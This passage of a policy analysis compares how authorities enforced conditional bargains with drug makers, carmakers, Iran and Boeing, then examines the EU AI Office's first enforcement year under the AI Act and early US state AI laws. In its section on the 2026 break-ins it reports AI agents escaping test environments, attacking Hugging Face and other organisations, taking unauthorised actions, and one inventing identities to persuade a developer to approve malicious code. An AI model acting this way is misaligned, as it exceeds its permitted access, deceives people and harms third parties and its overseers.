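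The law lets the FDA decide when to use these powers. HHS OIG later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had approved despite objections from its reviewers or outside advisers. Two of the three have since left the market, and the trial for the third is late. OIG recommended clearer rules on when the FDA's internal council should advise on an approval, but the FDA agreed only to keep better records, according to Pharmacy Times (2025).

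### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1996 EU leaders and the European Parliament set a goal that new cars should emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, according to *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment. Two years later the European Commission accepted a promise from the carmakers' association, ACEA, that fell 20 grams short of the goal, and did not propose a binding limit. The Commission could defend this because it expected better consumer information and national car taxes to deliver the rest. But the carmakers controlled only their own part of the plan, and the Commission could not make governments change their taxes.

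ACEA promised an average of 140 g/km by 2008, a cut of 25% from the 1995 level of 186. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same by 2009. The agreement also set an intermediate target range of 165 to 170 g/km for 2003, according to DieselNet's *EU*. This target was loose, because carmakers could meet it by making only 35% to 46% of the promised cut in the first eight of the thirteen years from 1995 to 2008, leaving most of the cut for the last five.

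In 2000 the EU set up an official scheme to monitor the average emissions of new cars, so everyone could see the industry's progress. But the promise covered all ACEA members together, so if the average was too high, no particular company had broken its word. A carmaker that invested heavily in efficient engines also shared the credit with rivals that did not. This made free-riding, which economists had predicted for such agreements, a real risk.

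The only sanction was the threat of a law. The Commission could propose one, but passing it required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, several of which had large car industries.

Average emissions fell from 186 g/km in 1995 to 158 in 2007, according to Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. They reached about 154 in 2008, roughly 70% of the cut the industry had promised. It is hard to know how much the agreement contributed, because fuel prices and the growing popularity of diesel cars would have lowered emissions anyway.

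The Commission carried out its threat, announcing a new approach in February 2007, before the deadline had passed. The EU adopted a regulation on 23 April 2009, which the environmental policy institute IEEP (2022) describes as a response to the failure of the voluntary approach. The regulation set an average emissions target of 130 g/km that applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012, rising to 100% from 2015, according to IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*.

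The carmakers gained a good deal of time, since their first binding duty came 14 years after their 1998 promise. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would have given a cost that far away less than a quarter of its full weight. The law was also weaker than the EU's original goal, requiring 130 g/km by 2015 instead of 120 by 2010. This outcome is close to what Glachant's model of non-binding agreements predicts when an impatient industry faces legislators who are open to lobbying.

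The regulation corrected the two main weaknesses of the promise by giving each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and setting a fine that grew with the excess. Until 2018 a company paid €5 per car for the first gram above its target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars at 5 grams above its target would have owed €235 million, and the Commission did not need to decide how serious the breach was.

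Average emissions then fell by nearly 5 grams a year from 2008, twice the earlier pace, to about 120 g/km in 2015. The law was probably one reason, but national taxes and the recession also pushed buyers towards smaller cars. Researchers later found that carmakers' official test results had fallen much faster than emissions on the road, so part of the improvement existed only in the laboratory. A stronger sanction had given carmakers more reason to lower their test results, whether or not emissions on the road fell too.

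### The Iran nuclear deal and its snapback clause

From 2006, the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can be used in power stations or, when highly enriched, in nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, six governments and the EU accepted some enrichment. The UN lifted its sanctions, and the EU and the United States lifted many of their own.

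In return, Iran promised that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a weapon, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored declared sites closely and could ask to visit undeclared ones. Disputes over access to undeclared sites had to be resolved within 24 days. This bargain had the most thorough verification of the four.

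The remaining penalty was the snapback clause. If a participant notified the Security Council of significant non-performance, the Council had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief (UN News, 2025). Unless it passed, the old sanctions returned automatically. Any of the five permanent members could veto the resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

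The United States, one of the deal's enforcers, was the first participant to abandon it. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the country and began to restore American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits. The sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, so most large European firms left, and Iran lost much of the benefit it had been promised. From mid-2019 Iran openly exceeded the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and had cut back the inspectors' access.

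The threat of revoking relief gives leverage only if a party that complies can expect to keep the relief. After the American withdrawal in 2018, Iran had little relief left to lose, so the threat of snapback had lost much of its force years before anyone carried it out. Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the deal was too weak because its main limits would expire and it did not cover missiles. Even if they were right, the withdrawal made the existing limits harder to enforce.

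In the view of most other Council members, the United States also lost its legal right to use the clause when it left. When it tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, they replied that it was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025. Their right to do so would have expired that October. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. They said Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister said his country had made good proposals of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

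Legally, the clause worked as designed. The resolution to continue the relief needed nine votes in favour. On 19 September it received four, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia and China then tried and failed to delay the result. The sanctions returned on 27 September under six earlier resolutions, which the US State Department listed in a statement that Rudaw published. Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed an ordinary proposal for new sanctions.

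The practical results were much smaller. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and by the time the Europeans acted, Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. The bombing had stopped enrichment, at least for a time, so this was not a result of snapback. Inspectors also no longer knew where Iran's existing nuclear material was, and snapback could not help them find it. Iran responded to the return of sanctions by announcing that it would suspend a recent inspection agreement with the IAEA, so restoring sanctions made verification harder.

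Economic pressure also rose less than the legal change suggests. American sanctions had already kept most Western companies away for seven years, and Russia and China denied that the restored resolutions were valid. The British and American representatives insisted that every UN member had to comply, but a snapback clause can only restore the obligation. Each government still has to inspect cargo, freeze accounts and prosecute its own companies. A coalition on AI with the same clause could face the same problem if its members disagreed about whether to apply it.

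The deal may still have been worth making. It kept Iran's enrichment at low levels under close inspection for more than three years, which the demand for zero enrichment had not achieved.

### Boeing's deferred prosecution

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control system called MCAS contributed to both crashes. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about when the system could activate. The deception helped Boeing avoid a requirement for expensive simulator training, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

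In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day, it agreed to postpone the prosecution for three years and to drop the charge if Boeing kept the terms. Prosecutors chose not to appoint an independent monitor, partly because they believed that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* sets out these terms.

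Boeing promised to pay about $2.5 billion and to run a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud. Most of the money, $1.77 billion, was compensation for airlines, minus anything Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million went to the victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had saved by avoiding the simulator training. A fine equal to the gain would deter a company only if detection and punishment were certain, though the compensation made Boeing's total much larger.

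Prosecutors relied mainly on Boeing to reveal its own breaches. The company had to report on its programme at least every three months and to disclose any evidence of fraud against regulators or customers. The department had six months after the agreement expired to decide whether Boeing had kept it.

Prosecutors could declare a breach at their sole discretion, revive the charge, and use Boeing's signed admission as evidence. But the maximum fine for this offence was $487.2 million, twice the company's gain, and the department had agreed to recommend that a court deduct what Boeing had already paid. Breaking the agreement therefore exposed Boeing to at most another $243.6 million in fines on the original charge. The larger threat was a criminal conviction, which can lead agencies to exclude a company from government contracts.

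On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. On 14 May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Their letter did not mention the accident (MPR News, *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution*, 2024). Prosecutors may have found the breach without the accident, but the timing makes this hard to know.

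Much of the evidence had existed for years. In a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), prosecutors listed the warnings Boeing received during the three years. Employees had filed hundreds of internal reports about colleagues wrongly stamping work as complete. Boeing had also received many reports that workers removed parts without recording it, and the FAA had taken formal and informal action over this since 2019. In April 2024 Boeing disclosed false stamping at its Charleston, South Carolina, factory. An independent monitor with access to these reports might well have warned prosecutors earlier.

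The prosecution then took more than a year to settle, and the terms changed. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve probation and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected this deal in December. In his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024), he objected to a clause on diversity in the choice of monitor and to the small role the deal gave the court. He also wrote that the government's attempt to ensure compliance had failed.

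In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to a more lenient deal, under which they would drop the charge in return for another $243.6 million in fines, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million of spending on Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. Boeing would not have to plead guilty, and a consultant of its choosing would replace the monitor. Prosecutors argued in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) that Boeing had improved its programme and that the FAA had placed full-time inspectors in its main factories. The relatives of more than 110 victims supported the settlement or did not oppose it, while others wanted a trial.

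Fortune (2025) reported that the department also said a jury might spare Boeing any further punishment if the case went to trial. O'Connor rejected this argument as unserious in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because Boeing had already signed a confession covering every element of the crime. He agreed with the families that the settlement did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe. But American judges have much less power to reject a prosecutor's request to drop a case than to reject a proposed guilty plea, so he had to grant the dismissal on 6 November 2025.

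After the court reviewed the plea more strictly and rejected it, the parties reached a weaker settlement that the court could not refuse. A new administration had also taken office in January 2025, so the rejection may not have been the main cause. Even so, outside review of one kind of deal gives the parties a reason to choose another kind that is not subject to review.

The families appealed and lost. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had released the Justice Department from the 2021 agreement. It also confirmed that prosecutors could bring the charge again if Boeing broke the new agreement. According to the case timeline in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the appeal ended on 18 June 2026, more than two years after the finding of breach.

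Boeing paid $688 million in a new fine and compensation for breaking its promise, and it had to spend the further $455 million on itself. But the department, which had threatened to prosecute, promised a second time not to, again without requiring an independent monitor. A company that watched this case would reasonably expect a breach to cost money and would worry less about a conviction.

### Reversibility, detection and the cost of using the sanction

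| Bargain | How the authority could reverse the relief | How a breach came to light | What using the sanction cost the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated drug approval | Withdraw approval, through a slow procedure until 2022 | A public database showed late trials | Long disputes, and patients lost a drug that some believed in |
| Carmakers' promise | Pass a new law | Official figures showed average emissions | Years of negotiation with governments that had car industries to protect |
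| Iran nuclear deal | Restore UN sanctions automatically after 30 days | Inspectors reported it, until Iran restricted them | Less access for inspectors, and a dispute with Russia and China |
| Boeing agreement | Revive the charge at prosecutors' discretion | Boeing's own reports and the FAA's inspections | A trial against a major manufacturer and military supplier |

Iran and Boeing both broke their promises even though their relief was the easiest to reverse, which suggests that the ability to reverse relief is not enough to secure compliance. But Iran had already lost most of its relief for another reason. Boeing's breach was at least partly a failure to build a good enough programme, and the agreement did not say exactly how good it had to be. Managers may not have known that they were in breach, and a threat has less effect on people who think they are complying.

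A lack of information explains little of the delay in the other three cases. The FDA knew which trials were late, the Commission published the emissions figures, and Iran announced many of its breaches itself. All three bargains set a date or a number. Boeing's promise to maintain an adequate programme is closer to what AI developers usually promise, since there is no agreed number for how safe a model is. To enforce a promise like that, a regulator needs access to internal reports as well as the power to punish.

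The drawbacks of using the sanction seem to have mattered more. In every case, using it meant a dispute or some harm to the authority's own aims, so the authority usually waited or looked for a milder alternative. This lowers *q*, so a smaller penalty that is imposed more often can deter more than a larger one. A $30 million fine that a regulator always imposes has twice the effect of a $300 million penalty so disruptive that the regulator imposes it one time in twenty.

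Both authorities that redesigned their bargains reduced this burden. The EU replaced the threat of a new law with a fine that anyone could calculate from the emissions figures. Congress made it easier for the FDA to withdraw a drug and let the agency require the trial to start before the drug goes on sale, when refusing approval is much easier.

An AI regulator is also likely to find it harder to reverse a release than to refuse one. Ordering a company to withdraw a model would disrupt the hospitals, businesses and public agencies that relied on it, and they would probably join the developer in opposing the order. The disruption would grow as more people used the model. If a regulator lets a developer release a model before finishing its safety tests, it should therefore expect withdrawal, its strongest sanction, to become harder to use with every month the tests are late.

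## The European Union's code of practice and its first year of enforcement powers

No law backed the European carmakers' promise, and the EU took years to pass one. For general-purpose AI models, the law came first. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, almost a year before the code of practice appeared, so companies already knew what they would face if they refused to sign. The code is therefore the closest real test of whether a regulator can soften its terms and still enforce what remains, though the Commission has had its full powers only since 2 August 2026.

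### What the Act requires and what the code adds

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Because the most advanced models may pose "systemic risks", or risks of large-scale harm, their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

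The Act states most of these duties in general terms, and the code makes them specific. For example, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Such deadlines help a regulator because a late report is much harder to dispute than the adequacy of a safety programme, which a company can argue about for years.

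### How the drafts changed

Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, taking comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The first draft, in November 2024, named six kinds of systemic risk. By the third draft, in March 2025, the list that every company had to assess no longer included two of them: large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final text, in July 2025, kept the shorter list of four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company decides through its own process whether its model poses other systemic risks.

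The copyright chapter also became weaker. The third draft asked companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, had followed website owners' instructions when gathering datasets the companies obtained from others. The final text dropped this request. The safety chapter still calls for testing by outside evaluators, but excuses a company that has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

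The drafters did not attribute changes to particular participants, so it is hard to say who obtained what. Model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, besides the meetings open to everyone. Google and Meta publicly complained in February 2025 that the draft went beyond the Act, and the US government's mission to the EU objected in April. Publishers and civil-society groups wanted stricter terms and protested against the third draft. The changes described above went in the direction developers wanted, which suggests their lobbying had some effect, but the drafters also had their own reasons to shorten a long and complicated text.

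The dropped check on datasets may matter more for enforcement than the shorter list of risks. A company that never asks where its data came from has no record for the AI Office to examine, so breaches are harder to detect. The shorter list matters less because the code cannot narrow the Act. The Commission still counts threats to fundamental rights, which can include discrimination, among the risks that the most advanced providers must address. But a signatory that followed the code and overlooked such a risk would have a good defence, because the Commission approved the code as an adequate way to comply.

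### The signatories and their year of good faith

Soares reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission went ahead without reopening the text to persuade Meta to join.

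Industry wanted a delay as well as a softer code. In early July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause or grace period. Within a month, the Commission had promised to treat the code's signatories as acting in good faith for a year, and in November it proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems. A developer following these events would have learned to take the Commission's refusals somewhat less seriously.

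The good-faith year, however, gave signatories no extra protection from fines. The Act had already postponed the Commission's power to fine any general-purpose model provider until August 2026, so Meta could not have been fined either. In its guidelines, which EUbusiness reproduced, the Commission said the AI Office would work closely with providers in the first year, "in particular those who adhere to" the code. Signatories therefore got help and a friendlier tone. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. He is a lawyer who represents model providers, so he saw it at first hand, though from the companies' side.

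In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about AI-assisted hacking, EU officials wanted access to the most capable models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that talks with OpenAI were under way while cooperation with Anthropic was proving more difficult. The Commission had to rely on the companies' cooperation because its power to demand access to a model did not yet apply.

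Compliance was also poor with the duty to publish a summary of training data, even though anyone can check whether a summary exists. Many developers had published only cursory summaries, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But this doesn't show that leniency caused the poor compliance. Companies faced no risk of a fine whether or not they signed the code, and some of the missing summaries may not be due yet, because models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

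### What the Omnibus changed for general-purpose models

The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers did. Its best-known change was to delay the rules for high-risk systems. The duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the date on which the Commission could begin to enforce them, stayed the same, although news reports sometimes describe the delay as applying to the whole Act. Christoph pointed out in May, while the package was still being negotiated, that the delay would not directly affect the articles that let the AI Office request information, evaluate models and order changes.

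The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power in one respect. National authorities would normally supervise many AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office now supervises such systems, along with those built into very large online platforms and search engines. For both kinds of system, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq, which may turn up evidence that a written request would not.

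Member states tried to limit these new powers during the negotiations. A first compromise text would have required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected a breach, while a second would only have allowed it to, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. Both were negotiating drafts, but the difference matters a good deal for leverage. A duty to act raises *q*, the chance that a detected breach leads to a sanction, because the regulator cannot decide that a case is too awkward to pursue. But it also leaves less room to reward a company that cooperates, and might push a small office to spend its time on trivial cases.

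### Powers and staff

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the main powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. They increase roughly in severity, but the Commission does not have to use each one in order.

| Power over providers of general-purpose models | What it allows | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and explanations | August and October 2026, with further questions by November |
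| Model evaluation | Obtain access to a model and test it, if necessary with outside experts | None |
| Corrective measures | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | None |
| Market restriction | Limit a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it | None |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times the maximum penalty under California's SB 53. Mondaq notes that the same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation.

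The AI Office has a small staff to use these powers. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 employees in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 working on safety, mostly with technical backgrounds. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risk, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which is consistent with the other figures if she counted only one of the two teams.

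The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Soares found that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported the expansion as already under way. Even if all 38 joined the compliance and safety teams, those two teams would have 110 staff in total. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

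Whether the AI Office has enough staff depends on how it uses them. Its two teams have 72 people and more than 30 companies to question, or about two people per company, and those people also have to write guidance and follow new research. Touzet therefore recommends concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models. That would probably reduce the most serious risks, but smaller developers would learn that the office is unlikely to examine them.

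### From the break-ins to the plan for formal proceedings

The incidents now testing the Act happened just before the Commission could enforce it. In mid-July 2026 an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. On 31 July officials said both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

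The UK's AI Security Institute also had trouble containing these models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had. According to a summary of the institute's report in *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs during its cyber tests in late July. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code.

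The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler and Wright both date the first formal requests for information to 24 August, whereas Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Monday the 24th fits her account. She wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on or just before Saturday the 29th, which may explain the confusion. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

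The Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. The other went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them.

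Her explanation suggests that the AI Office sorted companies by how they behaved during the year of leniency, when it could not compel them, and sent formal demands first to those that had ignored it. This resembles Harrington's scheme, in which a good record brings lighter supervision. The difference in treatment was small, since a letter is little burden to a large company, but it gave companies some reason to answer the next informal question.

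Dialogue with the Commission did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information for long. On 1 September the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies. They voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the formal requests, according to a Euronews article cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By 9 October AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had named the two companies as recipients. On the same day the Commission convened a special meeting of its *AI Scientific Panel*, a body of 60 independent experts, to discuss models that had escaped control and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

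*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies more specifically how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security afterwards. Both companies replied. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings, which could begin in December or slip to January. By 6 December the Commission had not announced a decision.

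### Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the New York Times called the Hugging Face break-in a murky area for enforcement for this reason. Lawyers whom Euronews consulted doubted that the rules apply to a model in testing.

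In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but said that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argued separately that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

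The second reading would give the Commission more leverage than the official's. Under the official's reading, two companies could run the same dangerous test with the same poor safeguards, and only the one whose model reached a European target would have broken the law. The Commission could punish accidents but would have little say over the precautions that prevent them. Under the second reading, it could act against poor precautions even if nothing escaped. The text of the Act gives this reading some support, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Companies can reply that this duty applies only to models already on the market and cannot override an exemption for models that are not.

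Whether the exemption applies may depend on the facts of each case. If an escaped agent ran on a model that the company already sold in the EU, it would be hard to call the episode research on an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but this probably would not help the Commission, because the Act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent that breaks out of a closed environment is nearly the opposite. If the agent escaped from a test run by someone else, such as the British institute, it would also be unclear whether the developer or the tester was responsible.

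A second difficulty is that the break-ins the two companies disclosed in July happened before the Commission could fine anyone. The duties already applied, but a company could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. July 2026 was also the last month of the good-faith year, and both companies had signed the code. EU courts sometimes hold an authority to its precise assurances, but the Commission's assurance covered signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments, and the Commission never promised to overlook a cyberattack on another company.

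This may be why the Commission asked what the companies had changed since. If a developer left the same weaknesses in place after 2 August, the Commission could pursue that failure without relying on what happened in July. It could also pursue a false or incomplete answer to its questions, because the company would have given it after the penalties took effect. A case over such an answer would be easier to win, but it would establish only that companies must answer the AI Office truthfully, leaving open how well they must contain a model during a test.

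### Early penalties or dialogue

Before the powers took effect, SaferAI and other organisations wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". The signatories argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. She also warned against waiting for a visible accident before looking at biological risks or loss of control. A later letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow its information requests, if necessary, with every further step, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

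A Commission official, however, told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers while watching the market and the concerns of national regulators and citizens. Virkkunen wrote at the end of August that the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies meet their obligations. In the Commission's view, then, dialogue is the normal way to obtain compliance, and penalties are for when dialogue fails.

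Evidence from the American paper mills supports the campaigners, since fines changed behaviour at mills that had not been fined themselves, while formal notices did not. An information request is closer to a notice than to a fine. In the calculation above on a new regulator's reputation, developers put the chance of a fine at about 76% if the regulator had fined the first breach and 18% if it had let the breach pass. Suppose a developer faces a maximum fine of €600 million, has a 50% chance of being caught, would pay three years later and discounts future costs by 30% a year. The expected fine then has a present value of about €104 million if the regulator fined the first breach and €25 million if it did not.

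If the Commission imposes its first fine too early, a court could annul it because the Act did not cover the test, and developers would then expect even less enforcement than if the Commission had waited. The duties are new, no court has interpreted them, and both companies can afford a long case. The campaigners' argument for acting early supports opening an investigation more strongly than imposing a fine. Formal proceedings would show that the Commission is willing to act and would give it time to find out whether its legal theory holds.

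The Commission also has to consider how its choice of investigations affects companies' willingness to disclose incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own incidents, and they are the only companies named in reports of planned proceedings. Punto Informatico writes that Virkkunen also told the scientific panel about incidents involving Google DeepMind and Meta. There may be good reasons for the difference, for example if those incidents were less serious or affected the EU less. But if developers conclude that they will be investigated only for incidents they report, they will report fewer, and the Commission relies heavily on these reports to detect breaches. It could reduce this risk by giving credit for prompt disclosure when it sets fines and by treating a failure to report as the more serious offence.

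European politicians have begun to complain about the pace. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's political family, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. He spoke less than two months after the powers took effect, which is early to judge any regulator, but the incidents were already more than two months old.

### Pressure from the United States

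Most of the companies the AI Office supervises most closely are American, and the US government has openly objected to European fines. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension.

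The threat can weaken enforcement even if the United States never acts on it. A fine against an AI developer might lead to tariffs on European carmakers, whose governments would then press the Commission to be careful. That prospect makes the sanction harder to use, as the interests of national car industries did when the EU had to replace the carmakers' promise with a law. According to Uuk's October summary of a New York Times report, the Commission had not decided whether to increase regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

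Virkkunen has been consistent in public. She told Grobe (2026), in *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules*, that the EU and the US should treat their differences over digital rules with respect, not as a source of confrontation. In the autumn she said that the EU would continue to enforce its rules and seek an international agreement, despite Washington's opposition. The Google fine is better evidence of the EU's willingness to enforce its rules than these statements, because the Commission imposed it knowing how Trump was likely to react. But the Commission has decades of experience and court victories in competition law, whereas its first AI case will also test what the law means.

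American pressure may also change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement, and von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss the subject but would take time. The president still largely controls trade policy, so the election will probably affect a future treaty more than a decision due in December or January.

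### What the Commission kept and what it has yet to use

The concessions to developers did not change the maximum fine, the duties in the Act or the date of enforcement. The good-faith year ended on schedule, although the Commission had just agreed to delay another part of the same law. From August, officials who had depended on voluntary access and documents could demand answers, and they did so when they found the material that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. On this evidence, a year of leniency with a fixed end did not stop the regulator from becoming more demanding once it had the power. The critics' prediction that one concession leads to the next fits the duties for high-risk systems better than those for general-purpose models.

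What the Commission gained from the year is less clear. Its August requests suggest that it knew which companies had cooperated and which had not, and Mätzler writes that the AI Office had "done its homework". But it probably could have learned as much while holding the power to fine, and it could then have insisted on access to Mythos. The delay may do the most harm if a court decides that the most serious incidents so far happened a few weeks too early to punish.

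Nobody outside the Commission yet knows whether it would fine a leading developer or take a popular model off the market. The AI Office has also not shown that it can test a frontier model well enough to contradict the developer's claims about it. The Future Society and its co-signatories stress this point because the most demanding duties rest largely on companies' own declarations. Paying for more evaluators would address the problem without a change to the Act.

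The copyright requests may show sooner than the break-ins whether the Commission is willing to punish companies. A missing training-data summary is easy to prove, the exemption for testing does not cover a model already on sale, and the violation continues until the company publishes a summary. The duty already applies to models that entered the market after August 2025. If a company with such a model has neither published a summary nor been fined a year from now, legal uncertainty will not explain the lack of a fine.

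## American laws narrowed to win passage, and the dispute over preemption

Unlike the EU when it negotiated its code, American states had no existing law to fall back on, so legislators and developers bargained over the statutes themselves. A state that gave up a power to get its bill passed lacks that power today unless an older law supplies it.

### What the bills lost

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, was weakened before California's legislature passed it in 2024. Lima-Strong (2025) recalls in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that the original text would have required developers to determine that a powerful model lacked hazardous capabilities before releasing it. The final text required reasonable care instead. The change may have won votes in the legislature, but Newsom vetoed the bill. He then asked a group of researchers to recommend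 a policy, and Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, to fit their report.

The version of *SB 1047* that Newsom vetoed would still have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The law that replaced it, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident".

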